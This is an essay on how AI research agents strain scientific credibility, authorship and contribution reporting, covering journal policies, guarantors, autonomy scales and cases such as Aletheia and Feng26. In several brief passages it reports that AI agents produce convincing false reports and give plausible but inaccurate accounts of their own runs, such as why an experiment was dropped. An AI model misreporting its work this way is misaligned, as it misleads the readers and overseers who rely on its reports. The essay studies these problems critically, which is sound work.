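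Kamitani and Shirakawa think language models raise Pr(convincing | false) because developers train them to produce text that people find plausible, which is a different goal from truth. They cite a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT-generated scientific abstracts for genuine ones. Models now write far better. But that experiment tested whether abstracts seemed genuine, and Kamitani and Shirakawa did not measure how often a false paper from a current agent convinces an expert, so the 80% above is a guess about how bad things could get.

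Choosing the best of many attempts makes a convincing report even weaker evidence that its claims are true. If a false report has a 10% chance of looking convincing and a system produces 24 independent versions, the chance that at least one looks convincing is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. Even if every true report looked convincing, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to about 1.1. The AI Scientist's developers chose their workshop paper from 24 write-ups. Those write-ups were surely not independent, so the real effect would have been smaller.

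A study's evidence about the world comes from its primary data. Later steps, from making figures to writing prose, can preserve or lose that information but can't add to it, so better writing can't make up for missing evidence. A reviewing model that reads only the finished paper can't either, unless it brings independent information.

The choice of test can matter a great deal, as Kamitani and Shirakawa show with an example from their own field, reconstructing what a person saw from brain activity. An image generator can produce a realistic picture even when the brain data contribute almost nothing. They suppose that genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, a ratio of only 1.06. But if the test is to identify the true image among 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, a ratio of 90.

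They also recommend running the whole procedure, including any selection of results, on material where there is nothing to find. To test a research agent this way, someone could shuffle the labels in a dataset and count how often the agent still produces a convincing paper. This would directly estimate Pr(convincing | false), at least for that kind of error.

### How well the premises stand up

Impersonal prose hides the observer in individual sentences, but less so in a paper as a whole. As nineteenth-century authors wrote less personally, they paid more attention to method, and they signed their work. Readers no longer learned that the observer had a head cold or that the telescope wobbled, but they often gained a procedure that other people could follow.

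Readers have always relied on more than prose. They could consider the author's reputation, trust the referees or wait for someone to repeat the experiment. If readers can still do these things, prose that takes little effort to produce does less harm.

Replication still works as a check, since fluent writing will not make a failed experiment work. But researchers often replicate a study because they are suspicious of it, as Hardwig noted, and a well-written false paper may not arouse suspicion. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest that correcting false findings takes years to decades, whereas an AI agent can write a paper in hours.

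Referees mostly see the same prose as everyone else, as they did with The AI Scientist's workshop paper. An author's name does not show whether the author checked the work.

People fabricated results long before there were computers, and Boyle suspected the alchemists of it. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that researchers were reporting only their best results, and letting test data leak into their analyses, well before generative AI. Some false reports have always been convincing, but they are now easier to produce. A human forger needed training, time and a willingness to risk a career, while an agent can produce a plausible false report in an afternoon, and may do so by accident.

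When convincing prose carries no information, a reader's confidence goes back to where it started, which may be fairly high, so readers needn't disbelieve everything an agent writes. About four in five of the Kosmos statements that scientists tested held up. Someone reading a similar Kosmos report could reasonably start near that figure, or lower for interpretations, and should not adjust it because a sentence is well written. Prose matters even less for a claim that an independent check can easily settle, such as a formal proof that a computer can verify.

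Returning to Boyle's style, with its leaks, failures and hedges, would not solve the problem, because a language model can add a crashed run, a faulty sensor or a modest "perhaps" as easily as it can write a passive sentence. Such details were more persuasive when they took effort to invent. Now they can appear in false reports about as often as in true ones.

A statement that the third run failed with a memory error is useful evidence if readers can open that run's log, and if the program that ran the experiment wrote the log without help from the model that drafted the paper. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend checks that are easiest to pass by doing the work. Detail can meet that standard only if it is tied to records that would be harder to forge than the experiment would be to run.

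## Authorship: who answers for a report

Records can show that an experiment ran. When a record is missing or two records disagree, the reader needs someone to ask, and usually looks to the names listed under the title. Authorship, meaning a place on that list, carries both credit for the report and the duty to answer for it. Readers and publishers also use the names to tell who owns the text and where its ideas came from.

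### Four functions of one list

Hiring committees use authors' names to award credit. Editors and investigators use them to find the person who must explain or correct a mistake. Publishers need an owner who can license the text, and readers assume the people named did the thinking and the writing.

A scholar working alone fills all four roles, but larger projects often divide them. Boyle took credit and responsibility for experiments that Denis Papin had performed and written up. Under American law, a company can be the author of a copyrighted work that it hired people to create, but it can't be an inventor (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, 2026).

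An AI agent may produce nearly everything in a report. It has no career that credit could advance, and American authorities have refused to grant copyrights or patents to AI systems. Most of the debate over AI authorship is about whether an agent can take responsibility for the report.

### The medical editors' criteria

Many journals take their rules on authorship from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

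1. The person contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. The person drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. The person gave final approval of the version to be published.
4. The person agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

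Everyone who meets all four criteria should be an author, and everyone else who helped belongs in the acknowledgements. Raising money, providing general supervision of a group or helping with the writing is not enough on its own. Anyone who meets the contribution criterion must get the chance to meet the other three, so a team can't exclude a colleague by withholding the draft. Authors should also know which co-authors are responsible for which parts.

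In January 2026 ICMJE added a Section V on the use of AI in publishing. Its *Use of AI by Authors* says journals should not list chatbots or other AI-assisted tools as authors, because such tools "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Humans are responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. They should review and edit the AI output, be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, and never cite AI-generated material as a primary source. They must also disclose their use of AI, and editors may treat failure to do so as misconduct in some circumstances.

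These rules fit a person who writes with an AI tool better than one who has the tool do the research. Suppose a biologist gives an agent a hypothesis, reads the finished draft critically, approves it and promises to look into any complaint. The biologist arguably meets all four criteria without having opened any of the agent's logs. Another change from January comes closer to addressing this problem, with ICMJE (2026) now saying that all authors should be able to review the data behind a study's results and that editors may ask which authors did so.

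### The argument from accountability

Most publishers exclude AI systems for roughly the same reason as ICMJE. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An author must be accountable for the report.
2. Being accountable requires being open to questions about the report and to sanctions if it is false.
3. AI systems are not open to questions and sanctions in this way.
4. Therefore AI systems cannot be authors.

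Resnik and colleagues give the fullest recent defence, which they base on moral responsibility. They argue that someone is morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it, had a duty concerning it and are a moral agent, meaning that they can understand duties and want to fulfil them. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has caused the damage but isn't a moral agent. The parent who should have been watching meets all three conditions. Like the child, an AI agent can cause an outcome but isn't a moral agent, so the scientist who set it to work is the one who meets all three conditions.

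Resnik and colleagues see too little evidence that current AI agents have the properties they consider necessary for moral agency, such as consciousness, self-awareness and emotions like guilt. They also point out that journals need an author's consent to publish, which only a moral agent can give. They accept that AI systems may become moral agents, but say this is no reason to treat them as such now, just as the fact that eight-year-olds will be adults in ten years is no reason to let them vote.

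Basing authorship on moral agency makes a rule about bylines depend on a hard philosophical question, and some philosophers set a lower bar for such agency. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes a more modest argument from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals. The committee argues that AI tools can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences because they are not legal entities. A journal can apply that test without a theory of consciousness, although a change in the law could invalidate the argument.

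### Must every author answer for the whole report?

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, rejects the premise that authors must be accountable for the report. In much of medicine, specialists at many sites contribute parts that nobody else on the project can judge. A data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and even the lead author often can't vouch for every part. Physics has gone further. The paper that verified the Higgs boson lists only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and names nearly three thousand people at the end.

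ICMJE may mean only that an author must be able to get a problem investigated. Levy thinks that is too weak, because an administrator with no part in the research could do it.

Levy describes three options. Journals could stop requiring accountability, in which case some AI systems may already qualify as authors. They could enforce the rule strictly, which would disqualify many people and leave some important papers with no author. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own part. This last option would change current practice least, but Levy accepts that it would still exclude AI systems, since they can't answer for their part either.

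Resnik and colleagues respond that someone must be responsible when data cannot be reproduced or a flawed analysis harms patients. That is a good reason to require at least one accountable person for every report, but not to require that every author be accountable. A commenter on the mathematics blog Silicon Reckoner proposes that journals list an AI system as a co-author with no responsibilities, since the human authors answer for everything anyway. The proposal is consistent, but readers could no longer assume that each name belonged to someone they could question. Naming the system on a separate line would give them the same information about the source.

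### Questions and sanctions

Journals already list some authors who can't answer questions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society and publisher, requires authors to be identifiable human beings who take full responsibility for the content. Yet its policy, as quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, allows an author who died before publication to remain listed if the estate or next of kin agrees. This exception does little to weaken the case for requiring authors who can answer for their work, because the dead author did the work knowing that others could hold them responsible for it, and living co-authors can usually answer questions.

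An AI agent can answer questions about its work at any hour and at length, but a language model asked why it dropped an experiment will give a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened in the run. The developer may also have updated or retired the model by the time someone asks. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each agent a tracking number, like the serial number on a microscope, so that researchers can link errors in different papers to the same agent. They admit that it is unclear when an updated system becomes a different one.

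Sanctions are even harder to apply to an AI system. A journal could ban a model, and a developer could retrain it to make fewer false statements. Resnik and colleagues compare this to a mechanic repairing or replacing a faulty fuel pump without blaming it. Retraining might well improve later reports, but this report would still lack an author who checked it because they would have faced consequences if it were false.

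### Papers with machines on the author line

A few researchers listed ChatGPT as an author on papers in the winter of 2022–23. Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, recount the dispute that followed. Jenkins and Lin argued that a system could be an author if it contributed substantially, while Thorp opposed both naming AI systems as authors and using them to prepare manuscripts. Most journals took a position between these two and allowed researchers to use the tools if they disclosed it.

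Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system as first author and making human co-authors optional. Readers therefore knew what had produced the papers, but the requirement did not make the AI system any easier to hold to account.

Project Rachel gave an AI system an invented scholarly identity, Rachel So, and published papers under that name in 2025. According to the project, other papers cited So's work and So was invited to review a manuscript. *AI Co-authorship in Academic Publishing* (So, 2025) surveys the debate over AI authors. Its heading gives a name, an email address and the year, but does not indicate that the author is an AI system.

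The survey reports that a systematic review had found 104 scholarly works listing AI tools as authors by November 2023, and a paragraph later that ChatGPT was a co-author on "at least four articles". Both could be true, since the sources may have counted different things, but a careful reader would want to email and ask. Any person who replies is doing an author's job without being on the author line, and a reply from the model gives the reader more generated text to check.

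### The person who ran the system

Excluding AI systems from authorship can leave a paper with no one who qualifies as an author. Someone who types one prompt and receives a finished paper the next morning may have contributed too little to qualify. Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem.

Some argue that people should take a substantial part in the research from the beginning. Failing that, a person could audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce some of the experiments. Inventing work so that somebody can earn a place on the byline seems odd, but these tasks would at least help readers. Hurshman et al. (2025) are more permissive. They compare a person who uses a language model, under certain conditions, to a senior author who sets a project's scope and vouches for its integrity but writes none of the text. They argue that journals that accept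 such senior authors should also accept this use of AI or fundamentally revise their authorship criteria.

The comparison with senior authors works only if the person can vouch for the result. Senior authors normally rely on colleagues who did the work and can answer for it, but a person who runs an agent alone has none. A scientist can accept the blame for a whole Kosmos run immediately, but needs far longer to understand the code behind it well enough to explain it.

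Resnik and colleagues give human users three duties. Users should oversee the agent closely, as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They should disclose what it contributed. After publication they should remain accountable, which includes answering questions from scientists and the public, sharing data and code, correcting the record and responding to allegations of misconduct.

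The duty to remain accountable is strict, because universities don't usually hold a professor fully responsible for a student's fraud. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge this but think it would be worse if nobody were responsible. American federal rules count reckless behaviour as well as deliberate fraud as possible grounds for a misconduct finding, and Resnik and colleagues regard using AI to conduct research without reviewing the output as reckless. They concede that such a case would be unprecedented and that institutions need clearer guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness.

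Fear of such a finding might make researchers more careful. Resnik and colleagues offer a framework for overseeing agents, but no evidence that people who follow it catch more errors. For now, readers who see a human name on an agent's paper know who is responsible for its errors but still have to find out what that person checked.

### When the company answers

Naming people as authors can mislead readers about where the work came from. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, and the technical paper named only "OpenAI" as its author. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* took the same position, arguing that attribution should be honest and that putting people's names on proofs the system had produced alone would misrepresent what the system did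 and what human intellectual work involves. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

A company is a better candidate than a model in several ways. It has a legal identity, money and a reputation to lose, and it will probably still exist when someone finds a mistake. But a company name doesn't show which person understands the argument. ICMJE accepts a group name only if the corresponding author identifies the members who take credit and responsibility. The ACM doesn't allow collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name individuals to publish in an ACM journal. Computational Complexity recommends listing everyone who worked on the model, as the ATLAS physicists did, with at least one corresponding author.

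OpenAI's arrangement also offended some mathematicians. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, calls on mathematicians to affirm the humanity of authorship. The blog Silicon Reckoner quotes one of the declaration's authors, who called it "extremely political" for OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. The blog acknowledges that the declaration's position is also political and doesn't follow from any universal concept of an author.

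OpenAI is surely right that a human byline would have given a false picture of who found the proofs. But a paper can disclose the source elsewhere and still name someone who will answer questions. The company also accepted a fairly light burden, because a computer can check a proof in Lean. A drug company that made the same promise about an agent's clinical analysis would be vouching for data that few outsiders could examine.

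The case for naming the company as author weakens once the public can use the model. If an outside mathematician solves a problem with a released model, Computational Complexity treats the model as a tool and the mathematician as the author, who should disclose how the model helped. That seems sensible, since the company may never have seen the result.

### Guarantors

Medical editors were looking for a way to separate these functions long before language models. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel argued that authorship suited papers with one author but had broken down as teams grew and their members specialised. Too many names diluted responsibility, and readers could not tell who had done what. They proposed replacing authors with contributors and publishing a description of what each had done. Some contributors would also be guarantors,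 responsible for the integrity of the entire work.

The proposal meets Levy's objection, because a statistician could earn credit for the statistics without claiming to answer for the surgery. It also suits research by AI agents, because a journal could accurately list what the system contributed and require a person as guarantor. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik similarly suggest that research teams have an "AI guarantor" who oversees AI-assisted contributions and takes responsibility for their integrity.

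In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) wants journals to keep only the guarantor, an "identifiable, sanctionable human" who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts the consequences if they are not. Schuklenk has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years and now hears from people who submit two or three full-length manuscripts a week. Editors can't find out who wrote a manuscript, because detection software is unreliable and nobody can verify what authors report about themselves. Schuklenk would therefore attach responsibility to submitting a manuscript, however it was produced.

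This is the most practical proposal for journals, and it lets them stop guessing who or what wrote the prose. But Schuklenk goes too far in treating a manuscript's origin as irrelevant to its merits. Who composed a sentence may not matter in a philosophical argument, but in an experimental paper it matters a great deal whether a number came from a measurement or from a model filling a gap, and a referee can't always tell from the text.

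A warrant is also only as reliable as the checking behind it. Someone who submits three papers a week can sign a warrant for each, and will take them seriously only if journals investigate complaints and punish false warrants. Readers would learn more from a guarantor's statement if it listed the checks the guarantor had done, such as rerunning the main analysis or reading every cited source.

### Grading the contribution

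In *Rethinking Publication*, Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) propose judging a report's quality separately from the human contribution to it. They argue that publication has always certified both that the knowledge is sound and that a qualified person contributed enough to claim it. With automated research systems, which they call pipelines, the first no longer implies the second.

Reviewers would first judge quality as they do now, regardless of what produced the work. They would then judge whether the best pipeline available at submission could have made the same contribution. If so, the work would be placed in Category A. Category B would be for work that needed human judgment at identifiable stages, and Category C for work whose basic idea no current pipeline could reliably have formed.

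Suppose a pipeline catalogues how closely gene activity in mice matches that in humans with inflammatory disease. The catalogue is Category A. If a researcher realises that a poor match reflects different proportions of a type of blood cell in the two species, rather than a real difference in gene regulation, the work moves up to Category B.

Journals would reserve slots for the best results of current systems on agreed problems, to help reviewers judge what a pipeline can do. Challengers could later dispute a grade by running the best available pipeline on the evidence that existed at the time of submission. Lu and colleagues tested the scheme on two invented submissions, which can show that its rules are consistent but not that real reviewers would agree on the grades.

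One of their own examples suggests that reviewers might struggle to tell who made a conceptual leap. They credit Otto Warburg with the idea that cancer cells' unusual use of sugar serves growth, but later researchers proposed that. Warburg himself blamed damaged mitochondria. If such credit is hard to assign after decades of scholarship, a referee with a few weeks will find it harder.

The scheme also relies heavily on ordinary review. Lu and colleagues argue that wrongly giving a machine's work the top grade does no harm to knowledge, because the knowledge is valid. That assumes the reviewers judged the work's quality correctly. The workshop reviewers who scored The AI Scientist's paper high enough for acceptance did not mention the overlap between its training and test data.

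The separate list of four levels of human involvement is the most useful part for readers who want to know who answers for a report. An idea-originator supplies the question and does not claim to have verified the work. An endorser has reviewed the output and accepts responsibility for its quality. A co-director has steered the system at identifiable points, and a full author has verified everything. Labelling a paper this way would at least show when a check is missing, but if the only human is an idea-originator, nobody answers for how the pipeline carried out the work.

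### Asking authors to explain themselves

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are testing whether authors understand what they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the program committee's reasons. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee fears a flood of submissions, talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own results, and more mediocre papers.

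Some theory conferences, including ITCS, already allowed only human authors. The STOC 2027 call repeats this rule, makes authors fully responsible for the contents of their papers, and limits each person to five submissions. Authors must also give their names and make their papers public. The committee, which calls the new policies experiments, wants authors to stand behind their work and submit finished papers instead of rushed drafts.

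Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one listed author must appear on screen and explain the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but a person must give the talk. The video can't correct an error or supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers need not watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

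The public list of STOC submissions contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect. Watching one video for each would take between 555 and about 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours per committee member. That workload is manageable for a conference, but might not be for a journal with a small staff.

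A video is better evidence of understanding than a signature, because an author who has never engaged with the proof will find it hard to explain for half an hour. But the talk is prepared, so an author could rehearse a script a model wrote, and nobody interrupts to ask why a particular step is true. Only one author has to appear, and someone who explains the main idea well may never have checked a lemma on page 60. A nervous speaker with a correct proof might also do badly. A short live interview about steps the reviewers choose would be harder to fake but take more of their time.

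STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help reviewers identify authors who don't understand their papers. Outside readers will have less evidence than reviewers, because the conference will not release the videos.

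## Contribution: who or what did each part of the work

A contribution is a specified part of the work done by a specified person or system. Rennie and colleagues proposed in 1997 replacing authors with contributors and describing what each of them did. Authorship determines who answers for the report, and provenance is the recorded history of a particular claim. For example, Denis Papin contributed experiments, but Boyle was the author. The provenance of a single pressure reading would be the trial and the notes it came from. A reader could know that Papin worked the pump all year without knowing which readings were his.

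### Fourteen roles for people

Many journals describe contributions with the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, which appeared in 2015 and became an American national standard in 2022. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) defines the taxonomy's 14 roles and gives example tasks for each.

In CRediT, conceptualization covers the research questions and aims, and methodology covers the study's design. Six roles cover carrying out the study: investigation (running experiments or collecting evidence), formal analysis (applying statistics, mathematics or computation), software, data curation, validation (verifying results) and visualization. Funding acquisition and resources cover what the project needs, while supervision and project administration cover running it. The other two roles are writing the original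 draft, and reviewing and editing it. CRediT roles do not determine who counts as an author. In 2024, 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers with full text in the Dimensions database used CRediT.

The roles assume that people did the work. Supervision includes giving team members personal advice, and one example of formal analysis is applying AI models to predict outcomes, which treats AI as the analyst's tool. If a report credited an agent with formal analysis, readers would learn that it did the calculations, but not who chose them, who decided which results to keep or whether anyone checked them. The validation role comes closest to providing this information, but a name beside it doesn't show which result the person checked or how. Credits for human teams have the same gaps, but readers can at least ask the analyst.

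*HIKMA* (2025) describes a partly automated conference that took 30 entries from dataset to published paper and presentation. Its contribution statement lists nearly all the CRediT roles but names a contributor for only one of them, original drafting, which it credits to a system called AI Scholar Frontier. It describes supervision as making sure the work followed the rules, without indicating whether a person or a program did this. CRediT exists to attach people to roles, so listing roles without naming people misuses it, though this is easy to overlook.

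Hosseini and colleagues recognize that research has changed since 2015, and mention AI as one reason to update CRediT's roles. But CRediT is still at version 1.0, and they report that the coordination and resources for a revision are currently unavailable.

A common workaround is to list people under contributions and AI under a separate disclosure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, do this carefully, naming who built the agents, who drafted the paper and who reviewed the agents' output. Both lists include analysis of the agents' logs, so readers know that people and AI shared that work but not which findings came from people and which from AI.

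*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes combining the two lists. Authors would declare what AI did under standard categories, such as hypothesis suggestion, data analysis and code generation, and name the person responsible for verifying each one. This would fill one of CRediT's biggest gaps, although the person responsible for a check may not be the one who did it.

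### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose grading mathematical results on two scales. Mathematicians they consulted wanted openness about both AI's role in a result and the result's importance. The team works with Google DeepMind, where they built Aletheia, an agent with separate components for generating a solution, looking for errors and revising.

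The first scale has three levels of AI autonomy. At Level H, people produced the core mathematics, and AI did only minor jobs, if any, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs that the authors could have supplied. At Level C, people and AI both contributed something essential. At Level A, AI generated the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The second scale measures a result's significance, regardless of how it was produced. Level 0 is about as new as a student exercise, and Level 1 is new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 is publishable in a reputable journal, Level 3 belongs in one of the top five general mathematics journals, and Level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A result graded C2 is therefore publishable and needed both people and AI. Feng and colleagues made Level 2 wide enough to include most professional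 papers because mathematicians would never agree on a finer ranking.

They also propose a human-AI interaction card, which lists the main exchanges in order and shows whether a person or a system acted in each. One card covers a C2 paper on networks. A person asked for a proof of an inequality, and a model supplied it. The person then asked for a harder extension, and Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas. The human authors worked out the details and found simpler proofs. Readers who saw only "C2" might have guessed instead that people supplied the strategy and AI filled in the steps.

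Each card ends with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. For work at Levels C and A, Feng and colleagues suggest that authors publish at least the exchanges containing the essential new ideas. These exchanges matter because a card is only a summary. One of their three cards uses five entries to summarize an exchange that they elsewhere call too messy to replicate exactly.

A single grade for a whole project also hides variation within it, so *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) applies its five levels to individual tasks. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 the AI answers questions, at level 2 it writes text or code but doesn't run the code, and at level 3 it carries out a whole task and waits for the next. At level 4 it runs one experiment after another under a research plan while a person steers and audits. The distinction between levels 3 and 4 is the most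 useful for readers because it shows whether a person reviewed each result before the next experiment began.

### Labels for text and records of decisions

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) provides labels for text rather than research. An author can apply the labels to a whole document, a section or a single paragraph. Form, Generation and Evaluation make up the core model, and Intent, Control and Traceability are optional.

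| Facet | Levels |
|---|---|
| Form: changes to existing text | F0 none; F1 spelling; F2 grammar; F3 local style; F4 overall structure |
| Generation: how the text arose | G0 fully human; G1 AI completion; G2 simple prompt; G3 detailed prompt; G4 conversation; G5 structured pipeline |
| Evaluation: who reviewed it | E0 nobody; E1 software only; E2 a person, in part; E3 a person, in full; E4 several stages or independent reviewers |
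| Intent: why the author used AI | I0 no use or unspecified; I1 language correction; I2 transforming existing text; I3 new text; I4 help with ideas |
| Control: who directed the work | C0 a person entirely; C1 AI within narrow limits; C2 a person guiding AI; C3 mostly AI, with human approval; C4 a largely autonomous pipeline |
| Traceability: what record exists | T0 none; T1 informal notes; T2 prompts or excerpts; T3 full logs, model identity and drafts; T4 independently verifiable records |

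Xexéo labels the article itself F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2. From these labels, a reader can work out that a person guided a long conversation with an AI system, took help with the ideas as well as the wording, reviewed everything and kept part of the record. The statement "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" would have conveyed almost none of that. But a person can review every sentence of a paper without rerunning its experiments, so E3 gives weaker assurance about a measurement than about an argument. Xexéo also admits that more facets mean more decisions for authors, who may tire, label inconsistently or give a false impression of precision.

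*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a human-AI dialog report that records decisions. After a project ends, its author rereads the conversation and numbers the turns that carry content. The report quotes the person word for word, in the original language, so that anyone with the record can check the report.

A "correction ledger" then counts the turns that changed the next technical step, the scope or the conditions for accepting a result. It counts corrections from person to AI and from AI to person separately, and leaves out changes of language or format. A turn is an inflection point if the next answer would have been different without it. For each inflection point, the report gives the decisive quotation, the human and AI contributions in separate columns, and a note on what the AI could have done better.

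Eigner and colleagues refuse to give an overall "AI share". They argue that a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of generated code and the author's final acceptance cannot be measured in a common unit, which seems right. The ledger's counts depend on a coding rule, so the report states the rule and gives both counts for borderline cases. Eigner and colleagues did not try the method on their own worked example, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

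### A paper with an agent's mathematics

*Eigenweights for arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality* (Feng, 2026), which Feng and colleagues call Feng26, documents the work of an agent built on Gemini Deep Think. Its only author is Tony Feng, one of the leaders of the Aletheia project. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the paper as "generated by AI without any human intervention".

People posed the problem. Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had derived a formula in arithmetic geometry that depends on constants called eigenweights. In *Arithmetic volumes of moduli stacks of Shtukas* (2026) they worked out many examples but had no general method. They also mentioned that another mathematician was working on a wider generalisation, so people already thought the question was worth answering.

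Google DeepMind had used one family of eigenweights, whose values Feng, Yun and Zhang already knew, as a test problem. A model eventually solved it, and the three liked its proof enough to use it in place of their own. The team then asked Aletheia to solve the general case. The interaction card lists three human requests, one each for groups of Types A, C and D, and a "fully correct solution" to each. Aletheia used methods from algebraic combinatorics, which the three did not know well.

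Feng and colleagues state that human authors used Aletheia's output to write the final versions of all their papers, including this one, because they believe only people can be accountable for a paper. Feng is this paper's sole author and is therefore accountable for it.

The public account was less precise. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* wrongly described a maths paper as "written entirely by the AI". Readers of the announcement could easily make this mistake, because "paper" can mean either the mathematics or the document.

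Who writes a paper matters to its readers. In August Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settled a famous question in geometry. Quanta Magazine reported that the accompanying paper, nearly 100 pages long, was written using Claude, and that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written".

Feng and colleagues grade Feng26 as A2. The CRediT entry and the dialog report below are reconstructions from their account.

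| Scheme | Entry for Feng26 | What a reader learns | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRediT | Feng: conceptualization, writing. Aletheia, if the journal allows it: methodology, formal analysis | Which kinds of work the person and the agent did | Whether anyone hinted at the answer; who validated the proofs |
| Autonomy table | A2 | AI produced the core mathematics, and the result is publishable | Who posed the question and who wrote the prose |
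| Interaction card | Three requests and three correct solutions | The person asked the questions and gave no hints in between | Who judged the solutions correct |
| Dialog report | Human column: the problem and the order of the cases. AI column: the method and the proofs | Which decisions set the direction, with the person's exact words | What happened before and after the conversation |

Even the writing is hard to assign under CRediT. It defines the original draft as the initial draft, which could mean Aletheia's output, but its example task is creating the first full version of an article, which Feng did. A journal that gives roles only to people would have to leave formal analysis blank or credit Feng with mathematics that Aletheia produced.

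In the dialog report, no human turn corrected Aletheia's reasoning, so the ledger could show zero human corrections. But the second and third requests each introduced a new type of group, which a strict coder might count as two changes of scope. Reporting "zero or two" with the counting rule gives readers more information than choosing one number.

All four records leave out how the project began. Feng and colleagues say that Feng26 grew out of a wider benchmarking effort in which AI made no progress by itself on most problems. A reader could think A2 describes what Aletheia usually does, but it describes one of the successes. The person who noticed that success and pursued it also contributed to the work.

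### A hint, a hundred attempts and a team

Suppose an agent fails to prove a theorem forty times. A researcher types "try induction on the number of edges", and the next attempt works. The agent did nearly all the work by volume, but the hint was essential, so the result is Level C in the autonomy table. CRediT might list the researcher under methodology without showing that the contribution was a single line. The dialog report handles this case best because it would quote the hint as an inflection point, and readers could judge how much it gave away.

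A model's output can also apply an idea that the researchers themselves published earlier. *The BMM symmetrising trace conjecture holds for all complex reflection groups* (2026) describes how its authors used a language model to write programs that tested many candidate solutions in parallel. For one reflection group, their own attempts had failed. They then recognised an application of an idea that two of them had previously published in the model's output, and it led them to the answer.

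Feng and colleagues would put a paper at Level H if AI contributed only by inspiring its authors. That rule partly fits here, because the output did apply the idea, but it took the idea's inventors to see its value. Other authors might have missed that value, or credited the model with something it had taken from the literature. The paper's short narrative explains this better than any level could.

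When a system picks the best of its own hundred attempts, none of the schemes handles this well. No person intervened, so Level A still applies, and an interaction card would show one request and one solution. A dialog report could also miss the other 99 attempts, because they are not turns in a conversation. Xexéo's G5 and C4 would show that the pipeline was autonomous but not how many attempts it made.

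A contribution statement should give the number of attempts, who or what chose among them, and by what measure. The number matters less for a proof that someone has since checked than for an experiment that a system picked because it had the highest score. Selection made a difference when the DeepMind team ran two versions of Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems. Most of the experts consulted judged four of one version's answers correct and five of the other's. Taking the better answer to each problem gave six correct answers. Feng and colleagues report both runs.

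A team of AI agents may have no single drafter to name. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) describes a study of starlight in which agents wrote code, searched the literature, made figures, and drafted and reviewed text in a loop. People supplied the problem, the database and earlier work. The agents flagged an odd pattern in how a magnesium signal varied among cool stars. A critic agent challenged the interpretation, a coordinating agent passed the concern on, and the human authors decided to keep the result and explain what further comparison it needed.

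Following one finding from agent to agent in this way is more informative than asking who wrote the draft. It would also help to know whether the agents ran on the same model. Eigner and colleagues warn that two AI systems can misread a claim in the same way and then agree, so a critic that shares the drafter's model may be a weaker check than the word "critic" suggests.

### Who keeps the record

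Authors usually write the contribution statement themselves, after the work is over, and they have reasons to distort it. Feng and colleagues say that AI's promoters gain from exaggerating its abilities, and that mathematicians have begun to overstate AI's part in their own work because doing so brings publicity. A researcher who wants credit for an idea is tempted to understate AI's part. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that every statement errs in the same direction.

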